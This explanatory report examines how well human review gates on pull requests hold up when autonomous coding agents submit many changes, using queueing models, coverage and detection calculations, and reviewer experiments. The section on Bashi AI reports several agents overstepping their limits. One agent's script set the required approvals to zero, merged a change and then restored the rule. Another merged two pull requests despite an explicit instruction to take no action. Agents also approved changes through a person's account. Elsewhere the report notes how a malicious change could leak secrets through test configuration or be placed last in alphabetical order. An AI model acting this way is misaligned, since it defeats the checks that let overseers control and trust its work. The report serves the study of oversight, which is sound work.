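# How well human review gates work when many autonomous agents submit changes

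## What a review gate is and what it is meant to stop

A review gate is a step at which a proposed change to a shared system waits until a reviewer approves or rejects it. Software projects use such gates for code, and some shared reference works use them for article edits. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal practice in software to 1976, when Michael Fagan introduced inspections. A small team met face to face with a written checklist, and no code went forward until someone had verified every correction. Volunteers on open-source projects later reviewed each other's patches by email. GitHub, a code-hosting site that opened in 2008, made the pull request the common form. A pull request is a change submitted for review that takes effect only if a maintainer, someone with the right to do so, merges it into the shared code.

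Reviewers look for problems before they reach users, and by reading each other's work they also maintain a shared knowledge of the code. For most of the history of code review, people wrote the changes, and the time this took limited how many they submitted. Coding agents, AI systems that write and submit changes with little or no step-by-step human direction, loosen that limit. Kamalı and colleagues argue that with AI, code takes less effort to write and more effort to review, and that review is now the main control over the quality of what AI produces.

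### The path of one pull request

An agent whose owner has no write access to a public project can still copy the project's code, find a bug, write a fix and open a pull request. Opening the request does not change the shared code, and a maintainer can close the request unread.

Automated tests usually come next. They run the submitter's code on machines that may have access to the project's passwords and permissions, so GitHub treats its own coding agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor and does not start the tests until a person presses a button. That person may have to decide before anyone has reviewed the change. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn this step off to get test results sooner, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Once the tests run, a project can block the merge until every required check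 is "successful", "skipped" or "neutral", according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, so a skipped check counts the same as a passed one. A pull request can stay open after a failed check while the agent pushes a fix and tries again, but *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging.

A reviewer reads the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and then comments, approves or requests changes. If a project requires approvals, only those from people with write permission count. The project can also require approval from a "code owner", someone responsible for that part of the code. If an administrator requests changes, the pull request cannot be merged until that administrator approves it or someone with write permission dismisses the objection.

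The approver no longer has to be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that an approval from Copilot's automated review can count toward the required number of approvals. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen files. In November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced Claude Ship, a similar product that reviews and repairs pull requests and approves those that a team's policy allows.

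A reviewer approves one version of a change. If the agent then pushes more code, the project can be set to discard the approval and require a new one. Without this or a similar protection, an author can add unreviewed content to an approved pull request, which GitHub describes as hijacking.

A person with write permission can then merge the change, or GitHub can merge it automatically when all the conditions hold. Busy projects often add a merge queue. Two changes can each pass the tests but break the system when combined, so the queue retests every change on top of the latest code and the changes ahead of it. By default, administrators can bypass all of these requirements.

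After the merge, the remaining remedy is a revert, a later change that undoes the earlier one. A maintainer can make it only after somebody notices the harm, and by then users may already have the faulty version.

### When the agent works inside a company

An agent outside a company needs someone inside to accept its change, but an agent inside may be working through that person's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London start-up with an engineering team of three, where Manji is technical lead. The company required one approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges into the main code from 3 to 16 October 2026, excluding those by a bot that updates dependencies, met this rule. For 71 of them (27%), an agent submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In some cases the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and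 in others Manji had left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded which were which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 changes a person looked at.

The same login could also change the gate's rules. On 29 September an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. In August an agent merged two pull requests despite having a research-only brief and an explicit instruction to take no action. Both incidents happened at one small company and were described by the person who directed the agents, so they don't show how common such incidents are. But the cause was a shared login with wide permissions, which other companies could easily have too.

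GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a rule that closes one such route. The person who asked Copilot for a change can approve it, but that approval does not count toward the required number. The rule works because Copilot submits under its own name, whereas the agents at Bashi AI had no accounts of their own. Even public repositories do not always record who decided to merge a change. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, studied the histories of 29,585 agent pull requests. In the rare cases where an agent had the authority to merge, the logs showed which account carried out the merge but not who had decided on it.

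People with merge rights can also skip approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared performance fixes by agents and by people in the same repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Of those approved, 95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's were merged. In the open-source project Airbyte, however, someone other than the author approved only 17 of the 162 pull requests by people, but 152 were merged, because authors merged 136 of the unapproved ones themselves.

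Anthropic's Claude Code team has a policy of merging some changes without human approval. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the company's own account of October 2026, describes the process. The agent tests its own work, and another agent reads the diff afresh. After the required tests, several AI reviewers search for bugs, others vote on the findings, and a separate review covers security. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge. Meanwhile, a classifier sorts the change by risk. Documentation and additions behind a switch need no human approval, ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest code needs approval from two. A second classifier can escalate a change to a person even when its risk level doesn't require it. If neither classifier escalates a low-risk change, the people best placed to stop it get involved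 after the merge. They are the employees who use the new version first, and the author and on-call engineer, who watch for problems.

### Four kinds of harmful change

An ordinary defect is an honest mistake that makes the system do the wrong thing. At Bashi AI, whose product analyses borrowers' finances, an engineer saw that two agent-built pull requests needed a fix to stop an invalid figure from passing as valid. The engineer approved both on condition that the fix came first. GitHub recorded the approvals without the condition, and both changes were merged with the defect still in them.

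Reviewers can see a defect if the mistake is in the changed lines, but often it is elsewhere. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives the example of a fault in existing code that a pull request happened to touch, where a person scanning the change would not immediately look. Both engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values.

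A security flaw is a weakness that an outsider can exploit. Suppose an agent adds a search box whose code puts whatever the visitor types directly into a database command. Ordinary searches work and the tests pass, but a visitor who types a command instead may be able to read or delete the records. A reviewer who knows this pattern can spot the flaw in a single line that looks fine to other reviewers. Omissions are harder to spot because the diff contains no wrong line, as when an agent leaves out the check on who may open a page.

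Some changes are deliberately malicious. A pull request might correct a spelling mistake and also edit the file that controls the automated tests, so that the next run sends the project's passwords to an outside server. GitHub tells people reviewing Copilot's work to be especially alert to changes in those files. The damage can happen before the change is merged, as soon as someone lets the tests run. A reviewer can see the harmful line, though the author has every reason to make it look routine. The reviewer can't tell from the line alone whether the harm was intended, because the same line could be an honest mistake.

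Drift is gradual deterioration through many changes, each of them acceptable when judged alone. For example, forty pull requests over a few months might each add a small function for reading dates because no agent looked for the existing one. A reviewer reading one of them sees one small function that works and has no good reason to refuse it. But when the date format changes, someone has to find all forty copies. Two changes that clash can make a test fail when the merge queue combines them, but drift may never make a test fail.

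A maintainer who knows the code well might object by the third duplicate. Reviewers do raise such matters. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Haider and Zimmermann analysed 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests and found that reviewers frequently raised refactoring, style and documentation, as well as testing and security. But to object to a duplicate, a reviewer has to know that the original exists, and the diff does not show that.

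### Gates on the change, on the submitter and on the rate

Tests, review, approval and the merge queue are gates on the change, because they examine what somebody has submitted. A project can also put a gate on the submitter. For example, GitHub lets administrators restrict who may push to a protected part of the code. Other rules are written policies, such as the open-source policies described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which generally permit AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. A gate on the submitter can keep out a malicious stranger before anyone reads their code, but it does little against a trusted contributor's honest mistakes. It also depends on how reliably an account identifies whoever is using it, and at Bashi AI accounts no longer did so.

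Gates on the rate of submission, such as a cap on open pull requests or a waiting period, can give reviewers more time for each change and slow the accumulation of small harms. They include no check of the code or its author, so they cannot detect a bad change. Any rule that makes submitting slower or harder adds friction, including a cap or a gate on the submitter such as an invitation requirement.

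### What the usual measures count

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Merge rate | Merged pull requests as a share of all those merged or closed |
| Review coverage | Share of changes that at least one human reviewer looked at |
| Detection rate | Share of harmful changes that reviewers identify, among the harmful changes they look at |
| Revert rate | Share of merged changes that a later change undoes |

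A low merge rate does not prove that a gate is strict, because many agent pull requests are rejected without a visible technical failure. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 agent pull requests from popular repositories, 353 of them rejected. Of the rejections, 35.7% showed a technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer's remark that the change did not work, 31.2% had workflow reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), the most common reason among 326 unmerged fixes was that another pull request had already solved the problem (22.1%).

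In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) attributed 4.4% of rejections to technical shortcomings and 1.1% to bugs or broken functions. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between these figures and Peralta and colleagues' 35.7%, since Peralta's team counted failing checks and Watanabe's team used a narrower category for implementation quality. By either measure, a high rejection rate does not prove that reviewers caught harmful changes.

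The merge rate can also hide a review gate's successes, because a pull request counts as merged even if a reviewer found a fault and the agent repaired it first. Peralta and colleagues found reviewer feedback or direct repairs in 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests, though these more often concerned missing tests, test configuration and project conventions than core functions.

Review coverage depends on who counts as a reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found recorded reviews on 71% of agents' pull requests in repositories that also had human-written pull requests. AI agents were the only reviewers on 57.6% of those reviewed pull requests, so people left a review on about 30% of the total. The share that people read could be higher, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record.

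It is also hard to decide whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody but this developer had examined 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the comparable share for human-written ones was 21.5%. The rate of independent review for agents' work is above the human rate if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and below it otherwise.

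Coverage also counts a glance the same as an hour's study. Separating substantive reviews, which are human reviews with at least one written comment, from silent approvals, which have none, partly fixes this. But careful reviewers may approve without commenting, and a comment can be weak evidence of careful review. Duma and colleagues found that about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent. At Bashi AI, one engineer approved eight pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. An engineer there told Manji that review agents draft such reviews and that the engineer checks the agents' findings.

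Detection rate most directly measures whether reviewers catch harm, but researchers cannot calculate it from ordinary project records, because a harmful change that nobody noticed looks like any other merge. They have to plant known flaws or re-examine changes whose flaws were found later. The rate also covers only the changes reviewers look at, so a project with excellent reviewers can still let in most harmful changes if its coverage is low.

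Revert rate, finally, measures how many merged changes somebody chose to undo. The Claude Code team tracks it alongside the incident rate, reasoning that if both rise, the team has moved human time from review to repair instead of saving it. Revert rate misses faults that a maintainer corrects with a further change and features that the team switches off. It can also include sound changes that a project withdrew because the timing was wrong. It is close to useless for detecting drift, because there may be no single change to undo.

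## How volume, detection and small changes add up

Reviewers can decide on only so many changes a day. As agents' daily submissions approach that number, each change waits longer, and once submissions pass it, the backlog keeps growing.

### Waiting times near full capacity

The simplest model of a review queue has one reviewer, who can decide on an average of μ changes a day, and agents that submit an average of λ changes a day. A change then spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) days in the system, counting from submission to decision. With capacity for 10 changes a day, the model gives these figures:

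| Arrivals per day | Mean time in the system | Mean number of changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| Above 10 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day, or 19%, quadruples the delay because of random variation. The reviewer can't save spare hours from quiet days for busy ones, when a backlog forms. At 9.5 arrivals a day, the reviewer has room for only half a change more than the daily average, so clearing the backlog takes a long time. At 12 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by about two changes a day and reaches roughly 100 after fifty days.

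The model assumes that changes arrive independently at a constant average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, that the reviewer takes changes in order of arrival, and that nobody withdraws a waiting change. Assuming a single reviewer makes little difference near capacity. With two reviewers who can each decide on five changes a day, the averages are 0.56 days at 8 arrivals a day and 2.05 days at 9.5. Assuming independent arrivals is a bigger problem, because one agent can open twenty pull requests in an hour, and such bursts lengthen the wait.

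Uneven review times also lengthen the wait. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula in which the wait before work begins is proportional to (1 + c²)/2, where c² is the variance of the handling time divided by the square of its mean. In the simple model, c² equals 1. The paper compares doing a task by hand with reviewing an AI draft and later repairing any errors the review missed. In its example, the task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. Reviewing a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and comes back as repair work, which raises the average to 51 minutes and makes handling times vary far more. If a task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for work by hand and 42 minutes for AI drafts, even though the drafts need less work in total. AI drafts have the shorter wait only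 above about 0.76 arrivals an hour. The inputs are illustrative, but the same thing could happen at any gate where missed faults return to the reviewers.

Waits can also be too long in a stable queue. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies the multi-reviewer version of the model to people who approve agents' actions. Under *SARC*, approval is useless if the average wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be reversed, so systems must deny any action that nobody can review in time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the organisation must slow submissions, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

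### Coverage times detection

A team can also keep the queue short by letting some changes through without human review. The share of harmful changes that reviewers catch is the review coverage multiplied by the detection rate. If they review 80% of changes and identify half of the harmful ones among those, they catch 40% of all harmful changes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where pull requests grew 3.1-fold while review coverage fell from 89% to 68%. The study did not measure how often reviewers catch harmful changes, so the calculation below assumes that they catch 50% of the harmful changes they review and that 1% of all changes are harmful.

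| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Harmful changes | 10 | 31 |
| Coverage × detection | 0.89 × 0.50 = 44.5% | 0.68 × 0.50 = 34% |
| Harmful changes that get through | 5.6 | 20.5 |

Most of the increase comes from volume. If coverage had stayed at 89%, about 17.2 harmful changes would still have got through. Better reviewing alone could not bring the number back down to 5.6, because at 68% coverage 9.9 harmful changes would get through without being reviewed. With full coverage, reviewers would need to catch about 82% of harmful changes to bring the number down to 5.6.

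The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to look at harmful and harmless changes. A team that sends its riskiest changes to people can let fewer harmful ones through. If reviewers looked at 90% of the harmful changes, about 17 would get through, regardless of the share of all changes they reviewed. More get through if an attacker makes harmful changes look routine. The calculation also leaves out anything that tests and automated reviewers catch.

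The fixed detection rate is probably the weakest assumption. Bartolucci and Vivo derive how a reviewer would minimise the combined harm from errors and delay. The reviewer checks a draft only if its apparent risk of error exceeds a threshold. This threshold is the value of the reviewer's time divided by the product of reviewing skill and the harm from an escaped error. Congestion raises the threshold because time is more valuable when every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one of their examples, the arrival rate stays the same but risky drafts become more common, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then approves drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of error without checking them, and spends less time on those still above the threshold. If real reviewers behave this way, coverage and detection both fall when the queue is congested, and more harm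 gets through than the table shows.

### Why most rejected changes can be harmless

Reviewers also reject harmless changes. Suppose they review 10,000 changes, of which 100 are harmful. If they detect 50% of the harmful changes and wrongly reject 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, they reject 50 harmful changes and 495 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the 545 rejected changes are harmful.

The share of rejected changes that are harmful depends heavily on how rare harm is. With the same reviewers, it would be 53% if 10% of submissions were harmful, and only 1% if one in a thousand were. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise the share in the original example from 9% to 34%. The gate in that example still reduces risk, since 1% of submissions are harmful but only about 0.5% of approved changes are (50 of 9,455). But a reviewer whose objections mostly turn out to be mistaken has a reason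 to stop objecting, and contributors have a reason to argue.

Automated screens that pass suspicious actions to people have the same problem on a larger scale. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. If there were also 100 harmful actions and the screen caught every one, about 99% of the alarms sent to reviewers would still be false. Sending every action to a person isn't necessarily safer. The same work cites a 2025 result in which targeted escalation improved the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

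A detection rate is also hard to measure when harmful changes are rare. To estimate a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, a team needs about 100 harmful changes. If 1% of changes are harmful, reviewers would have to review about 10,000 changes, and someone would have to find out afterwards which ones were harmful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends adding known errors to the stream of approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

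### When two reviewers miss the same things

A project could try to raise detection by requiring two approvals. If each reviewer misses half of the harmful changes and their misses are unrelated, a quarter get past both, so together they catch 75%. If they miss exactly the same changes, they still catch 50%.

Reviewers can miss the same harmful changes without consulting each other. Suppose half of the harmful changes contain a visible mistake, which any reviewer has a 90% chance of catching. The other half conflict with code outside the diff, and any reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing. Each reviewer catches 50% overall, but two together catch only 59%, and three catch 63.5%. Almost all the changes they miss conflict with code outside the diff. Showing reviewers the surrounding code would help more than adding a fourth reviewer who sees only the diff.

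Statisticians express this overlap as an effective number of reviewers. If k reviewers make errors with an average correlation of φ, they provide as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset the average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models at that correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Nine independent judges would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of those items. Disagreement among people about the items explained only a small part of the shortfall from independence,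 so the models also shared mistakes for reasons other than the items being hard for people.

Kohli's task was not code review, and a gate where any reviewer can block a change works differently from a majority vote. But if two code reviewers each caught 50% of bad changes and their misses were correlated at 0.39, together they would catch about 65%, compared with 75% if their misses were independent.

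Choosing better models does not necessarily reduce the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among those that shared a developer or base architecture. This matters when one model writes a change and a related model reviews it.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all produced by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The two models may have missed different errors, or the other model may have been a better reviewer. Song could not tell which, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the strongest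 outside model. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session. Song excluded one run because he could not confirm that its findings were unedited model output, and the remaining records of same-model reviews contain no raw output to check.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using a different model as the reviewer is not enough without a specification, a separate statement of what the code should do. Without one, the reviewer can only compare code with code and cannot notice a requirement that nobody wrote down. Song's results offer little support for this, because withholding the original request hardly changed the strongest outside model's score and slightly raised the scores of the two weaker ones. But Song did not test these differences for significance, and a short request contains much less detail than a full specification.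 A specification should help most with omissions, such as a missing permission check.

### How small changes compound

Adding reviewers does not help against drift if every reviewer is right to approve each change. Suppose each change makes a system 0.1% more complex, so that a reviewer who refuses any change that adds 1% or more would approve them all. After 1,000 changes, the system is 1.001 to the power of 1,000, or about 2.7, times as complex as it was at the start. After 3,100 changes, it is about 22 times as complex.

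The 0.1% is assumed, and the size of the result depends on compounding. If each change instead added 0.1% of the original complexity, 1,000 changes would double it and 3,100 would roughly quadruple it. Compounding is plausible where existing complexity makes the next change more complicated, for example when an agent has to handle forty copies of a function instead of one. Clean-up can offset the growth. If one change in ten removed 0.9% of the complexity and the other nine each added 0.1%, the total would stay about level.

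A stricter rule for individual changes would work poorly. To stop the growth, reviewers would have to refuse additions of 0.1%, which would block nearly every useful feature along with the duplicates. They would also have to measure differences that small, and a feature's benefit is usually much easier to see than the complexity it adds.

The same growth is much easier to see in the whole system. After 100 changes, complexity has risen by about 10.5%, enough for a regular measurement to detect. A team could count duplicated functions or measure overall complexity every hundred changes, and pause new features when the total passes a limit. Someone who knows the design could also read a whole part of the system from time to time, rather than a particular change. Such checks show when the team needs to clean up, though not which change is to blame. They cannot replace review of each change,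 since a single line that leaks passwords may not affect any measure of complexity.

Drift can also slow the queue. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a team in which accumulated technical debt, the extra work left by past shortcuts, raises both the rate of new bugs and the rate at which agents ask people for help. Suppose more complex code cuts the reviewer's capacity in the simple queue from 10 changes a day to 9. With 8 arrivals a day, the average time in the system doubles from half a day to a day. If capacity falls below 8, the queue grows without limit even though the agents submit no more than before.

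### A causal model from practitioners' accounts

Many developers say that volume, coverage and detection affect one another, though the calculations above mostly treat them as separate numbers. Agarwal and colleagues used such accounts to build a causal model of review. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and had AI systems label the ideas in a random sample of 3,100 that discussed code review. To limit bias, they gave one AI system a neutral brief, told a second to look for harm from AI and told a third to look for benefits. The final labels came from 2,669 of the documents. The researchers then built the model largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

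Agents produce more code, so reviewers have more to read. They read it less deeply and with less motivation, so they catch fewer faults. Polished code makes this worse because it looks safe, while reviewers who are sceptical of AI code read more carefully. Reviewers also struggle when nobody can explain why the code is written the way it is.

Some of the links form loops. Reviewers who skim learn less about the code and get less practice at finding faults, so their later reviews are less effective. Heavy review loads also leave developers less time to write code, and many practitioners think that people who stop writing code get worse at reviewing it. If these links are real, a temporary surge in volume could reduce detection long after the queue has cleared.

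Agarwal and colleagues did not test any of the 67 links, and they describe their model as proposed, not validated. Some links follow from how they defined the factors. Others rest on direct statements by practitioners, or on the researchers' interpretation that two factors tend to move together. The sources overrepresent vocal early adopters and include companies promoting their own products, and AI may have written some of them. Practitioners disagree about the direction of three links: whether automated review improves or harms code quality, whether it improves or harms security, and whether review policies shorten or lengthen the wait. The researchers suggest that policies shorten the wait if only risky changes need human review and lengthen it if every change does.

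The most important untested question for estimating total harm is whether a heavier load makes reviews shallower. If it does, a calculation that assumes a fixed detection rate understates the damage. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) offers indirect evidence from 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As these reviewers gained experience, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period. This pattern fits the idea that reviewers get used to approving agents' work. But the study tracked experience and did not vary load, and without known flaws in the changes, it cannot show that detection fell.

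In Agarwal and colleagues' own repository data, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. This appears to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be true. The repository data measure coverage, the share of changes that people review, while the other finding concerns what reviewers do once they look. If coverage rose from 50% to 88% while the detection rate fell from 50% to 28%, reviewers would still catch about a quarter of harmful changes. To test the link between load and detection directly, researchers would have to randomly assign reviewers different loads and plant known flaws in what they review.

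## Experiments on how often code reviewers find known flaws

To measure how often reviewers find flaws, researchers write a change with a known flaw in it, ask developers to review it as they normally would, and count how many describe the flaw in their comments. Many experiments also randomly assign participants to different conditions, such as different instructions. If one group finds the flaw much more often, the difference in conditions is the likely reason.

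### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 participants a 160-line change to review. The change let users register for a web service and contained two security flaws. When a certain database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. Two security engineers who tried the review beforehand found both flaws.

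Seventy-one percent of the participants had at least three years of professional experience, and 65% reviewed code daily. The researchers asked everyone to take the task seriously and to assume that the code passed its tests. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group got no further instructions. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same security instructions plus a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or one with seven questions chosen to fit this change. Both checklists covered the two planted flaws.

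| Condition | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-question checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-question checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across the three instructed groups, 46% of reviewers found the password in the log and 62% found the use of MD5. Overall, 72% of instructed reviewers (84 of 117) found at least one flaw, compared with 24% of uninstructed reviewers (8 of 33), which is a large effect for one instruction. Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. Only 43 of the 117 instructed reviewers found both flaws, and 33 found neither.

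The checklists made no statistically significant difference. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it does rule out a benefit close in size to the instruction's. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 said it helped, and some of them went back to the logging code because of it. A few others read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it.

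Participants' reasons for missing a flaw suggest why the instruction helped more than the checklists. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the password in the log most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security, such as the structure of the code, and an instruction can correct that. Those who missed MD5 most often said they lacked the knowledge or experience, and this was also the main reason among people who had the instruction but no checklist. A checklist question about weak algorithms doesn't help a reviewer who thinks MD5 is strong, as one participant with a checklist did. Three uninstructed participants said finding such a flaw was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed a separate security assessment would follow. The only uninstructed person who found the password in the log worked at a bank that emailed its staff warnings about that mistake.

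A permanent rule may not work as well as this instruction did. The researchers gave the instruction immediately before a single review, which may have led participants to expect a flaw. A sentence in a project's review policy would not create that expectation, and reviewers may stop noticing it after many pull requests. Many developers also believe they already follow such a rule. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 developers for *Software Security during Modern Code Review*. Only 9 mentioned security when asked what they look for in a review, but after the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it.

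### Familiar and unfamiliar flaws

Detection also depends heavily on whether reviewers have seen the kind of flaw before. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants a change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security. In one version, the code put an employee's ID directly into a database command, which is the same SQL injection weakness as in the earlier search box example. In the other, the code accepted a number without checking that it was within limits, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative number. Both flaws come from failing to check input, and reviewers could find either from the changed lines alone.

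After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. They invited anyone who had not found it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

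SQL injection appears in textbooks and in a well-known web comic. Among participants who caught it, the most frequent comment was that it was common and easy to notice. The unchecked number has no famous example, so reviewers have to work out for themselves how someone might abuse it.

The warning helped mainly with the familiar flaw. Of the people who had missed SQL injection, 46% found it after the warning, compared with 13% of those who had missed the unchecked number. Altogether, 60 of the 80 people who missed their flaw at first never found it. Eight participants had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability, so some may not have looked hard the second time. No group looked again without a warning, so some of the improvement may come from the second reading itself. The 2022 experiment avoids this problem because its participants were randomly assigned to receive the instruction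 or not.

Braz and colleagues planted the ordinary bug in both versions of the code to check whether participants were making an effort. In the first review, 76 of the 146 participants (52%) found it. Nobody found it in the second review, when those who looked again were looking for a security flaw. This could mean that a security instruction makes reviewers worse at finding ordinary bugs, but neither experiment was designed to test that.

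Reviewers also miss flaws when security is their whole job. In a 2013 experiment, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and two other common types. None found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Braz and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that manual security review is not very effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent difference in skill may be a difference in how readily they report a suspicion. A project that chose its reviewers by how many flaws they had found could get more false alarms too.

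No single detection rate therefore fits every kind of flaw. The 50% assumed in the coverage calculation above is close to the 52% for the ordinary bug in the 2021 experiment, but far too high for the unchecked number or for a password written to a log. If people review 68% of changes and detect 21% of the flaws in them, they catch about 14% of all such flaws. If they detect only 3%, they catch about 2%.

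### File order, existing comments and complexity

The order of files in a change can affect whether reviewers find a bug, even when the code stays the same. GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) put one bug in the first file of a five-file change and another in the last, then swapped the two files for about half of the 106 participants.

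One bug denied customers at one membership level a discount they should have received. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The other bug charged the wrong shipping cost for orders to the UK. When its file came first, 26 of 50 participants (52%) found it, compared with 24 of 56 (43%) when the file came last, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of them thought the position of the bugs had made no difference to them.

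The effect was clear for only one of the two bugs, so it is hard to say how much order matters in general. Still, putting the riskiest file first takes little effort. An attacker could also exploit alphabetical order by choosing a file name that puts the harmful code last.

Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source projects and found that later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of lines changed. This fits the experiment, but *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that review activity differs from review effectiveness.

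Existing comments could also bias reviewers, for example by drawing their attention to one kind of bug and away from others. Spadini and colleagues tested this by showing reviewers a comment that identified a bug. According to Fregnan and colleagues, the comment did not make reviewers overlook other kinds of bug. If the bug was of a kind developers don't usually look for, the comment reminded reviewers to look for more like it.

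There is less evidence about the effect of a change's size. The file-order experiment and the two security experiments did not vary it. Fregnan's team expected file order to matter more in larger changes, but kept to five files of about 50 lines each because they thought longer reviews would make more people drop out. They also cite work by Baum and colleagues, who found that reviewers with greater working memory were better at finding defects spread over several places in the code, but that the link was weak for other defects. If large changes strain working memory, they would probably hide spread-out defects most, though these experiments did not measure that.

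In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Singh and colleagues tested the effect of complexity more directly. They asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to a piece of code, and varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Singh's team found no statistically supported effect of the label. This is surprising because 61.1% of 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* said they require more evidence before approving a pull request by an AI than one by a person. Perhaps people don't do what they say, or perhaps they do it for whole pull requests but not for the single revisions in Singh's experiment.

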